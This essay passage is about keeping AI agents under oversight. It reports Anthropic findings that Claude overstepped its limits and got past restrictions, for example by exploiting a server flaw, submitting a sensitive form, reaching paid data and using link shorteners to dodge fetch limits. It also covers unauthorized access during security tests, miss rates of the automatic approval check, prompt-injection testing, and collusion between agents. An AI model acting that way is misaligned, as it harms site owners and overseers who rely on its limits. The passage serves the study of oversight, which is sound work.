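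Many users had already given up most of the protection, so the automatic check replaced very little for them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off, and nearly half of active users had written rules that allowed some shell commands in advance. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives less favorable figures from an earlier version. The check first runs a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged.

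| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous real actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the fast filter alone would block about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. The two stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones. The company accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. The two-stage miss rate of 17 percent is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

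In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, does not authorize an agent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic describes the system as a big improvement over no check, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

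The check is partly independent. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. But the check is also an Anthropic language model, and the research on correlated errors suggests that it will share some of the agent's mistakes. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person or, if nobody is available, ends the session. This response is fail-safe, and it reserves human review for rare cases, when a person is more likely to pay attention.

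Groups of agents need additional checks. When one agent delegates work to another, the second receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so even a dangerous task looks authorized. The system therefore checks the instruction when the first agent sends it, and can refuse it. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, but at that point it only adds a warning. This kind of check requires readable instructions, so it would be harder to build if agents exchanged vectors instead of text.

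In an outside test, Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection attacks, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to redirect an agent. None of 720 attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded with the automatic check on. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average without the check, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the check adds.

### Models that worked around restrictions

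Approval checks are less useful if an agent can find another way to do what they forbid. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites and servers:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted;
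- reaching data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and went around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some cases, but expects real users to give unclear instructions every day.

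*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) confirms that the company responded by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has verified its security and monitoring. This is one of the few software safeguards that resemble a physical barrier, because it does not depend on the model's judgement about which websites are acceptable. But it makes the evaluations less like real use, so it would be a poor permanent solution for agents that need the internet.

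People can rely on a network barrier without noticing that it is missing, as happened with a safeguard on the Cambrian line. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

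Finding these cases required searching more logs than a human team could review. A first scan of about 141,000 records missed a set that contained the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage of this scan had flagged. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The wider search found the four known cases and no others of similar severity, though a reviewer from the same model family as the agents may miss some of the problems they miss.

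The October cases concern restrictions on agents in general, not coordination between them. They matter for groups because one agent can give another what a restriction was meant to withhold. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, compares these cases with incidents in which OpenAI agents worked together to break into websites while searching for information.

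Anthropic has also added checks that run outside the agent. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for test environments that checks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents the agent from looking for another route, whereas the check in Claude Code lets it try again.

### Proposals for groups of agents, and European law

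Hammond and colleagues divide the dangers of groups of agents into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in one another's way; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate against people's interests. Better communication helps with miscoordination but can make collusion easier. For instance, pricing agents from competing shops could learn to keep prices high without being told to. An agent meant to check another is not independent if both gain from the same result. Hammond and colleagues therefore want developers to test how agents behave together and researchers to do more work on overseeing whole groups.

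Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed separate markets for agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect agents to trade with one another too fast for people to supervise directly. They warn that a market that grows without planning will probably have few barriers to stop a failure from spreading to the ordinary economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and several of the same colleagues, suggests limited connections outside the market, records that auditors can check, reputations for agents, and automatic halts. Agents would still coordinate freely within these limits.

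These designs have not been tested. The trading evidence suggests that details such as the distance between two limits could determine whether a halt calms agents or makes them act faster. A barrier around a market helps only if agents cannot trade outside it, and companies may prefer a market without one if it is cheaper.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act already requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit and education. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, the weakness Anthropic's testers showed.

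The Act generally does not require a person to approve each action. The main exception covers certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company could therefore replace routine approval prompts with an automatic check, as long as a person could still supervise and stop the system. Another article requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Investigators can examine these records, but the requirement does not guarantee that they can read the messages between agents.

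The oversight duty applies to an "AI system". The Act has no specific rules for a group of agents from several companies, so each company could have a working stop button for its own agent without anyone having one for the whole group.
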